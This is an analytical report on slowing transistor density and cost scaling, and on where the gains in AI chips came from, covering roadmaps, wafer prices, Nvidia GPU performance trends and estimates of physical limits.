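Researchers at imec develop processes with chipmakers and equipment suppliers years before production. In May 2026, imec's chief executive presented a roadmap that reaches the A3 node in 2038 and A2 around 2041. The table applies Bohr's formula to the roadmap's dimensions, assuming that cell widths, measured in gate pitches, stay the same.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
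|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 233 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 285 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 548 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 756 |

On the roadmap, density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, or one doubling every seven years. Shorter cells contribute a factor of 2.6 and the smaller gate pitch only 1.2. The roadmap's near-term projection, a 1.22-fold increase from N2 to A14, is close to the 1.23-fold increase TSMC plans.

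The later steps depend on stacked transistors. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec expected them to replace nanosheets at the A7 node, in the early 2030s. In September 2026 it still considered A7 the most likely starting point, but said that chipmakers might instead keep using nanosheets for longer or divide a chip into stacked layers, each made with a different process. According to TrendForce, A3 may also need a new kind of EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.75, compared with 0.33 for today's standard machines.

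### How far to trust a roadmap

Manufacturers' plans for the next two or three years have been fairly reliable lately. In 2024 TSMC scheduled N2 for the second half of 2025, and production began in the fourth quarter. A16 has slipped a little. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reported in April that volume production had moved from 2026 to 2027, while in November TSMC expected it to begin around the end of 2026, in line with its customers' product plans. But even short-term plans can fail badly, as they did with Intel's 10 nm node, which was three years late.

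Longer-term roadmaps have been less accurate. The industry once expected a successor to 193 nm lithography by 2005, but extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography did not reach products until 2019. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, compiled by engineers from across the industry, moved its projected date for an 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next and measures how finely manufacturers can print.

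A five-year delay could mean that shrinking is close to stalling. The roadmap instead attributes the delay to better layouts and advanced packaging, which have made finer lines less urgent. Backside power, for example, makes cells smaller without shrinking their smallest features. Packaging lets designers use more silicon instead of packing transistors more densely. TSMC plans a package for 2028 that holds about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory.

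Other improvements have only partly replaced finer lines, preserving most of the old gains in speed and power but little of the gain in density. Ryckaert wrote in *Scaling CMOS beyond FinFETs from nanosheets and forksheets to CFETs* that a new generation used to bring 15 percent more performance, 40 percent less power and half the area. TSMC says that N2 offers a "full node benefit", but this now means 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power, and only about 13 percent less area.

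Some evidence suggests that chipmakers are choosing to wait before adopting the newest EUV machines. These have a numerical aperture of 0.55 and can print features of 8 nm, compared with 13 nm for the standard machines. Intel finished acceptance tests on a production model in December 2025, and imec's roadmap has chipmakers using them at A14. But TSMC plans to do without them even for the later A13 and A12 nodes. In 2005, by contrast, chipmakers could not have bought a working EUV machine.

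SRAM fits the stalling explanation better. Chip designers want more on-chip memory, and any manufacturer that could shrink the cell would have a clear advantage. Yet TSMC's SRAM cell is the same size at 2 nm as it was at 5 nm in 2020.

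## What a transistor costs

Moore's 1965 article was about the cost per component. Density alone can't show whether that cost is still falling, because wafers have become more expensive. At recently reported prices, a transistor in a logic circuit costs about as much at TSMC's 2 nm node as at 5 nm. Analysts disagree about when the cost stopped falling, with estimates from the 28 nm node of 2011 to the 2 nm node of 2025.

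### From wafer price to transistor cost

Chip designers buy processed wafers from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. What they pay for each working transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer price / (usable area × density × yield)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that TSMC charges about $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3 nm one. If the whole wafer were usable and every chip worked, a billion logic transistors would cost

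- at 5 nm: $17,500 / (70,700 × 0.138) = $1.79
- at 3 nm: $20,000 / (70,700 × 0.215) = $1.32

That is a fall of 27 percent. But chips also contain memory and analog circuits, which shrank less. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) estimates that the density gain for a typical chip is only 1.3 times, which reduces the saving to 12 percent.

TSMC keeps its prices confidential, and published reports conflict. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and another of $25,000 to $27,000. Both reports put a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. The table uses $26,000 for the higher 3 nm price.

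| Step | Wafer price | Density gain | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm, typical chip | $17,500 to $20,000 | 1.3 | 12% lower |
| 5 nm to 3 nm, typical chip | $17,500 to $26,000 | 1.3 | 14% higher |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, logic | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.15 | 30% higher |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, logic | $26,000 to $30,000 | 1.15 | unchanged |

Comparing 5 nm directly with 2 nm avoids the disputed price. A 2 nm wafer costs about 1.7 times as much and holds about 1.8 times as many logic transistors, so each transistor costs only about 4 percent less. On-chip memory is only 1.2 times as dense, so each bit costs over 40 percent more. The cost per transistor may rise at the next step, A16. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumored price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer, which is 1.5 times the 2 nm price for at most 1.1 times the density.

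Large AI chips cost more per transistor than these figures suggest. Nvidia's B200 has two chips of about 800 square millimeters each, made on a version of the 5 nm node. About 65 such chips fit on a wafer. If 60 percent of them work, as Epoch AI assumes, the 39 working chips cover only 44 percent of the wafer. At the 92 million transistors per square millimeter of TSMC's high-performance 5 nm cells, a billion working transistors then cost about $6.

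### Why the cost used to fall

For decades, transistor density rose much faster than the cost of processing a square millimeter of silicon. The economist Kenneth Flamm explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) that each new node made processing more expensive, but manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. If cost per area stays constant and transistor area halves every three years, each transistor gets 21 percent cheaper a year. When the industry moved to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, the annual decline rose to almost 30 percent.

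Manufacturers last moved to larger wafers around 2002, when they adopted the 300 mm size. They had planned 450 mm wafers for the 22 nm node but never introduced them. Without the saving from larger wafers, the cost per area kept rising. At Intel it rose 2.5-fold between the 130 nm node of 2002 and the 14 nm node of 2014.

### The claim that it stopped at 28 nm

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Or-Bach later cited a 2023 talk by Milind Shah of Google, who said the decline "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) that show costs rising after 28 nm to levels last seen around 2005.

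These estimates may not be independent. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all the graphs of rising costs after 28 nm to a single IBS report based on a model.

Customers' behavior is better evidence of a stall around 20 nm. Flamm notes that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly about foundry costs. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years to move from 28 nm to 16 or 14 nm. A Samsung marketing director said that 14 nm had raised the cost per transistor.

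Costs probably fell again after that. In 2020 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that TSMC would charge $331 for a large chip at the 16 nm node, $274 for the same chip at 10 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm.

The 5 nm figure depends on a density gain and a wafer price that are both doubtful. CSET's prices imply that a wafer holds 1.8 times as many of these chips at 5 nm as at 7 nm. With the 1.52-fold density gain that Angstronomics measured, the 5 nm chip would cost about $280, a fifth more than at 7 nm. But Jones (2020) argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that CSET's wafer prices were too high at 5 nm and too low at the oldest nodes, so the real increase was smaller or absent.

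### Hutcheson's argument

Dan Hutcheson, a TechInsights analyst who championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, declared its economic form dead in October 2025. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), he argues that the cost of each square millimeter of wafer now rises faster than transistor density because the manufacturing process keeps getting more complex.

In an earlier note, *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson recalled that Moore expected the law to fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30 percent. When density doubles, a 30 percent increase still makes each transistor 35 percent cheaper. When density grows by 15 percent, as at 2 nm, any increase above 15 percent makes transistors more expensive. In Hutcheson's example, density grows 7 percent in two years while inflation raises costs by 8.2 percent. That example is weak because the price of a transistor rises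 only 1 percent while prices in general rise 8 percent, so transistors become cheaper in real terms. His argument therefore depends on wafer costs rising faster than inflation, and the reported 2 nm prices support him.

The analyst Bajarin (2026) models a steeper rise in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nm, close to the $6 calculated above, and will cost about $11 at A16. The A16 figure is less certain, and he gives a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He considers the cost roughly flat for several nodes before 2 nm.

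### Intel's figures and the price studies

Intel long provided the main evidence that the cost per transistor was still falling. Its head of manufacturing, Holt (2016), conceded in *Moore's Law* that the cost per area was rising faster than before but argued that density gains more than made up for it. By Intel's 2015 figures, the cost per transistor fell by almost 90 percent from 130 nm to 14 nm, and by 38 percent in the last step alone.

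Flamm found that Intel had revised its past figures for cost per transistor. In 2012 it showed investors an 89 percent fall from 90 nm to 22 nm, with the decline slowing after 45 nm. In 2015 it showed a 74 percent fall over the same nodes, followed by a faster decline at 14 nm. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of actual chips to a theoretical density that left out the extra room needed for wiring. The 2015 graph is therefore poor evidence that costs were falling faster.

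Economists have also looked for the slowdown in the prices of finished chips. The official US price index for microprocessors fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s but only 3 percent a year from 2011 to early 2015. The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) describes a study by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who thought this slowdown was largely an illusion. They argued that from 2006 Intel held its list prices steady while privately discounting older chips. Using only recently launched chips and adjusting for performance, they found prices still falling by about 40 percent a year.

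Flamm tested this explanation by comparing Intel's list prices with online retail prices for 163 processors from 2000 to 2010. If discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, retail prices would have fallen further below list prices as a chip aged. He found no such change. His own price index, adjusted for features such as clock speed and cache size, fell only about 3 percent a year from late 2010 to 2014.

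Flamm acknowledges that retail prices don't reflect private discounts to large computer makers. Intel also faced little competition from AMD after 2010 and set out to raise its profit margins, so its prices could have leveled off even if its costs kept falling. But the decline in memory prices slowed too. A South Korean export price index for DRAM, the main memory used in computers, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then stayed roughly flat for five years.

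### Prices, costs and production runs

A foundry's prices can move differently from its costs. Jones explains that TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half. Foundries keep much of that saving, so they earn higher margins on old nodes than on new ones. Old nodes therefore look cheaper relative to new ones in studies of manufacturing costs than in studies of prices. TSMC has also recently raised prices on existing nodes. TrendForce reported planned increases of several percent for 2026 on nodes from 7 nm to 3 nm, and TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) describes yearly increases.

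The cost of a transistor also depends on how many chips a company makes, because the company has to pay for the design and the masks however few it sells. Flamm cites estimates that a set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer if a product uses 5,000 wafers, and $20,000 to $36,000 per wafer if it uses 500. The second figure is several times the cost of processing a wafer. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at 14 nm.

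Intel sold more than 300 million processors a year, so it could spread these costs over many chips. Moving to a new node could make its transistors cheaper while making a small company's more expensive. Many small companies have stayed on older nodes for this reason.

### Factories, machines and researchers

The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a second law that Moore credited to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member (Conversable Economist, 2025). A leading factory now costs $20 billion to $30 billion, and an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm. That cost rose 75 to 88 percent while logic density rose about 79 percent, so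 manufacturers invest about as much per transistor of capacity as they did at 5 nm.

Research has also become more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The increase works out to about 7 percent a year, so research effort had to double about every decade to keep the pace constant. Density has grown more slowly since 2014.

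Rising effort does not by itself show when progress will stop. About 20 years ago, Hutcheson warned that research spending was growing 12 percent a year while chip sales grew only 6 percent, and that research would take an unaffordable 40 percent of sales by 2020. In *The R&D Crisis redux* (2025), he credits collaboration and mergers with preventing this, but thinks the industry may be close to a similar crisis. Fewer companies are left to merge. By 2012, Intel already expected that only Samsung, TSMC and itself would sell enough logic chips to justify leading-edge factories.

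### What an AI buyer pays for

Processed silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI breaks down the manufacturing cost in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, and The Business Engineer gives a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses the midpoint, $35,000.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor chips | $900 | 3% |
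| Memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Chips and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Other parts | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's research, other expenses and profit | $28,600 | 82% |

Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. At a 75 percent margin, a B200 would sell for about $25,600, and the processed wafer, including chips lost in packaging, would still account for less than 5 percent of that price. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, a B200 would cost about $1,100 more to make, or 3 percent of the $35,000 price. A company that makes cheap chips at thin margins could not absorb a doubled wafer price as easily.

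Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so they avoid Nvidia's margin and are more exposed to manufacturing costs. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of component costs across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in late 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024, while logic made up 13 percent. Memory prices therefore matter much more to AI buyers than the cost of a logic transistor.

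Scarcity matters even more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that demand had more than offset the price reductions from more efficient chips, and quoted a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was reaching its capacity limits. If supply caught up and competition cut the seller's margin to a hypothetical 30 percent, a B200 would sell for about $9,100. The processed silicon would make up about 12 percent of that price, so a rise in the cost per transistor would matter more to buyers.

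## Measured progress in AI chips and where it came from

AI chips have improved much faster than the transistors inside them. From 2016 to 2025, the peak performance of Nvidia's leading datacenter GPU rose about 200-fold, while its transistor density rose only about fivefold. The rest came from putting more silicon in each GPU and from designing circuits that do more arithmetic with each transistor.

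### Trends in 102 Nvidia GPUs

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Emanuele Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They assumed that each quantity Y, such as speed or price, grows exponentially:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, where t is the year. The researchers estimated the slope β with ordinary least-squares regression. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit arithmetic, β is about 0.484, so performance grows 62 percent a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

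The researchers fitted these trends to all 102 GPUs and also to the best GPU of each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Years to double | Growth per year, best GPUs | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 1.4 | 69% | 1.3 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 1.7 | 58% | 1.5 |
| 64-bit FLOP/s | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 | 30% | 2.7 |
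| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 | 9% | 8.5 |

Part of the gain in speed came with higher prices and power use. Across all the GPUs, 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year, without adjusting for inflation. For the best GPUs, 16-bit performance per watt grew 55 percent a year.

Nvidia also gained 16-bit speed at the expense of 64-bit speed. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but AI does not, so Nvidia has been replacing 64-bit circuits with circuits for shorter numbers. Its 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits. Nvidia can't gain much more this way, because its B300 has few 64-bit circuits left.

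Some of the measured growth in both the 16-bit and 32-bit trends comes from a switch to less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed of earlier chips in the 16-bit trend. In the 32-bit trend, they counted Nvidia's TF32 format as 32-bit from 2020, although its numbers have only 19 bits.

All these speeds are peak ratings, which Nvidia calculates at a boost clock speed that a GPU can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. The growth rates are still accurate if programs reach about the same share of the peak on each chip generation.

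### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the 32-bit performance of 47 AI chips doubled every 2.3 years between 2010 and 2023, close to the pace of Moore's law. Its later data cover about 170 chips from several companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their results with Epoch AI's:

| Growth per year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
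|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 36% |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 28% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The gap comes mainly from how each group treats tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speed for every chip that has tensor cores, so the jump in performance becomes part of their trend. Epoch AI tracks tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits and reports the jump as a one-time gain. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, chips in its 2023 data ran on average about 5 times as fast with TF32 on tensor cores, 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers.

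By a rough calculation, this choice accounts for more than half of the gap between 35 percent annual growth and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62 percent. Performance that doubles every 2.3 years grows 35 percent a year, or about 230-fold in 18 years. A one-time factor of 8 from 16-bit tensor cores raises the total to about 1,800-fold, which averages 52 percent a year. The choice of chips probably explains much of the rest of the gap, since Epoch AI gives equal weight to chips that few AI developers use.

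The faster trend better describes what Nvidia's customers got in the past, because tensor cores and ordinary circuits compete for space on the chip, and AI developers use whichever is faster. Epoch AI's slower rate is a safer guide to the future, because a company can introduce tensor cores only once. AMD's record supports this. In 2017, its best GPU was a fifth as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added similar matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 it was 12 percent ahead. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the growth rates they report will continue.

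### What a dollar of AI chips buys

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI weighted 24 AI chips by quarterly spending on each, because specifications alone don't show which chips people bought. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

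Epoch AI measured performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. US export controls use the same measure. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the number of bits raises the score only if it more than doubles the speed.

Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and its variants. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation. The three years include only one change of generation at Nvidia, so they are a weak basis for estimating a long-term rate.

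The GB300, the later Blackwell model, also gets part of its score from 4-bit arithmetic. In late 2025, the GB200 offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300, which has the same GPU as the GB300, runs 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. At 8 bits, the GB300 would offer only about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, less than the GB200. The GB300 accounted for over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so scoring it at 8 bits would lower that quarter's average by about a fifth.

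Google's TPU v6e had the highest score in that quarter, 5.9 times the H100's. But Epoch AI used what the chip costs Google, which doesn't include the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. The gap therefore reflects Nvidia's margin more than how well each company designs chips.

Older studies found slower growth in price-performance, though the differences are modest:

| Data | Period | Measure | Years to double |
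|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models, Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 |
| 26 of those GPUs, used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.1 |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.0 |
| Chips weighted by spending, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.7 |

The interval for the last estimate runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which is consistent with the two estimates above it. All four estimates depend on uncertain prices. Nvidia usually does not publish prices for its top GPUs and negotiates large orders privately. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis because they could not find reliable prices for them.

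### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 was its first datacenter GPU with 16-bit circuits, but it did not yet have tensor cores. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance, measured in bit-operations, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a chip of 610 square millimeters, or 25 million per square millimeter. The GB300's GPU has 208 billion transistors on two chips of about 800 square millimeters each, or 130 million per square millimeter. Density rose 5.2-fold and total area 2.6-fold, giving 13.6 times as many transistors. Arithmetic rose 200-fold, so arithmetic per transistor rose about 15-fold.

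The measured gain depends heavily on which chip is the starting point. The V100, which Nvidia released only a year after the P100, has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimeters. Its tensor cores do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with the P100's 19 trillion. The GB300's performance is only about 30 times the V100's.

| Source of the gain | From the P100 (2016) | From the V100 (2017) |
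|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Chip area | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic per transistor | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 30 |
| Growth per year | 80% | 53% |

Most of the increase in arithmetic per transistor therefore came in a single step in 2017. Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare them is by their logarithms. By that measure, density accounts for 31 percent of the gain since the P100 and 47 percent of the gain since the V100. AI chips have depended more on denser transistors since Nvidia introduced tensor cores.

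The factor of 15 since the P100 includes a factor of about 1.4 from clock speed, which rose from about 1.3 to just under 2 gigahertz, and another 1.5 from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. The remaining factor of about 7 comes mostly from tensor cores. Their effect is similar on the H100, which Epoch AI found runs about 15 times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary 16-bit circuits would account for a factor of 2, so the tensor cores account for about 7.5.

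The gain would be about 800-fold if measured in operations instead of bit-operations. That figure is 4 times larger because it counts each 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

Nvidia also had to raise its chips' power rating from 250 watts for the P100 to 1,100 watts for the B300. The table doesn't list power as a separate factor, but without the increase Nvidia would have had to slow the clock or leave many of the added transistors idle.

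Little of the gain per dollar came from cheaper transistors. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors for 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier. The remaining factor of 15 came from more arithmetic per transistor. The cost of making a transistor may have fallen further than the price per transistor, because the price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit.

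### How tensor cores save energy and space

Tensor cores spread the overhead of each instruction over many multiplications. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices every clock cycle. The product has 16 entries, each needing four multiplications, so the core did 64 multiplications and additions per cycle.

Suppose the overhead of one instruction uses 20 units of energy and each multiplication with its addition uses 1. If each instruction does one multiplication, that multiplication uses 21 units in total. If one instruction does 64, the total is 84 units, or about 1.3 per multiplication, which is 16 times better. If one instruction does 512, each multiplication uses about 1.04 units, a further improvement of only 1.26 times. Nvidia has enlarged the matrices in later generations, but larger matrices save little energy once most of the overhead per multiplication is gone.

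### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law suggests. It has no fixed definition. In 2020, the usual version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, which is 138 percent a year.

Epoch AI tested the 2020 version of the claim against its data on 470 GPU models and judged it "strongly overstated". The GPUs' speed doubled every 2.3 years, which gives only a 4.5-fold gain in five years. That test was too strict because it used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and left out tensor cores. But the claim also fails a fairer test using Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trends, which include tensor cores and imply an 11-fold gain in five years for all of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs and a 14-fold gain for the best ones.

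The 1,000-fold figure compares 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100's operations are 16-bit and the B200's are 4-bit, which accounts for a factor of 4. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the peak speed by skipping zeros. It works only if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which isn't true of many AI calculations. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year, and much of that came from adding tensor cores.

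Huang's law is therefore a fair description of how fast the highest performance figure on Nvidia's specification sheets has grown. It overstates the gain for developers who keep using the same number format, and it is a poor basis for forecasts.

### Which gains can continue

The number formats used in AI chips can't get much shorter. They have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Each halving also loses accuracy, and converting numbers to short formats takes extra work. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

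Single chips are about as large as they can get. A lithography machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at once, or 858 square millimeters, so Nvidia could make each of the GB300's 800-square-millimeter chips at most 7 percent larger. The newest EUV machines print only half that area, so moving to them could lower the limit.

Large chips also have more defects, so Nvidia includes spare circuits. The full H100 design has 18,432 circuits for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the H100s on sale use at most 16,896. Nvidia can switch off up to 8 percent of the circuits and still sell the chip as its top model.

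Advanced packaging gets around the size limit by joining several chips. Manufacturers place the chips side by side on a base with wiring much finer than a circuit board's, which lets thousands of connections run between them. Nvidia's K80 put two GPUs on one board about a decade before Blackwell, but data passed between them through a relatively slow switch. The connection between the two chips in a Blackwell GPU is fast enough for them to work as one.

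The same technique puts memory next to the processor. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack memory chips and connect the stack to the processor through a very wide interface. Nvidia first used HBM in the P100, one version of which could move 732 gigabytes per second. The highest figure for an earlier Nvidia datacenter GPU with ordinary graphics memory was 333 gigabytes per second.

Packages can still get much larger. TSMC's planned 2028 package would hold about ten large processor chips, compared with Blackwell's two. But ten chips would need five times as much silicon and, at the B300's power per chip, would draw about 5,500 watts. A larger package makes each GPU faster and speeds up communication between its chips, but it doesn't make each operation cheaper.

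| Source of gain | Can it continue? |
|---|---|
| Transistor density | Yes, but doubling takes about seven years on industry roadmaps |
| Area of a single chip | No, chips are within a few percent of the limit |
| Number of chips per package | Yes, at higher cost and power |
| Fewer bits per number | At most two more halvings, with a loss of accuracy |
| Tensor cores | Only small further gains |
| Fewer 64-bit circuits | No, Nvidia has already removed most of them |

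Designers may find sources of improvement that are not in the table. In 2016, few people outside Nvidia would have predicted how much tensor cores would add to performance. But for 16-bit performance to keep growing 62 percent a year, designers would have to find another improvement as large as tensor cores about every decade.

### Why capacity to run AI agents grew faster

Peak FLOP/s can also understate progress, especially in running trained models. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated how many AI agents could run on all the AI chips sold to date. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. The estimated number of agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose almost 80 percent, largely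 because of newer chips.

The estimate uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index includes FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart write in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that improvements in running models can be much larger than the increase in FLOP/s.

Memory matters so much because a chip running an agent has to read a lot of data from it. The model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip reads the model's weights and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves it from reprocessing the earlier text. An agent's text includes its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier steps, so its cache can become very large. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, and that the system has to move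 caches efficiently between chips.

A modest increase in memory can therefore greatly increase the number of agents a chip can serve. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes per GPU, 50 percent more than the GB200's 192. If an operator spreads a model with 1.6 trillion 4-bit weights, which take up 800 gigabytes, over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 100 gigabytes of weights. That leaves 92 gigabytes for caches on a GB200 and 188 on a GB300, so the GB300 has room for about twice as many agents.

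SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of that size, and measured up to 2.83 times as much output from a GB300 system as from a GB200 system. It attributed the gain to the GB300's additional memory. The 2.83 figure is the best result across a range of settings, so the typical gain is smaller. Both GPUs have the same number of transistors and are made with the same process, so none of the gain came from smaller transistors.

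Faster links between GPUs help too. NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs in one GB300 system so they can share weights and caches. Each GPU can then hold a smaller part of the model, which leaves more of its memory for serving agents.

These gains depend on memory makers as much as on the companies that shrink logic transistors. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) says that the supply of high-bandwidth memory is currently the limit on AI hardware production.

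## Estimates of where silicon chips stop improving

Roadmaps show what chipmakers plan to build, which may be well short of what physics allows. Several researchers have tried to estimate the physical limits directly, from how small a transistor can get or how little energy an operation can use. Their estimates of the remaining improvement range from none to a factor of about three million, mostly because they chose to count different things.

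### Epoch AI's model of GPU speed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, gives dates for the end of progress in GPUs. The researchers used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. They started with 21 characteristics and ended up with two, the number of cores (here, a GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits) and the node size in nanometers. The equation they fitted is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(node size)

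Speed here means peak 32-bit arithmetic speed without tensor cores. Nvidia's H100 has 16,896 cores and uses a version of the 5 nm node, so the equation gives about 47 trillion FLOP/s. The actual figure is about 67 trillion, so the estimate is decent for a chip released after the period the data covers.

In the equation, the number of cores alone accounts for 93.6 percent of the variation in speed, and adding node size raises this to 95.0 percent. Node size matters mainly because it affects how many cores fit on a chip.

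To project future speeds, Epoch AI extended both trends until they reached a limit. Node size had halved about every 4.8 years. Epoch AI treated 0.7 nm as the smallest possible node size because a 2020 prototype transistor had a fin about that wide, not much more than the size of a silicon atom. To allow for progress stopping sooner, it drew the limit at random from a range mostly below 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm. TSMC introduced its 5 nm node in 2020, and at that rate of halving, node size would reach 1.5 nm around 2028. Epoch AI's median date for reaching the limit is 2030.

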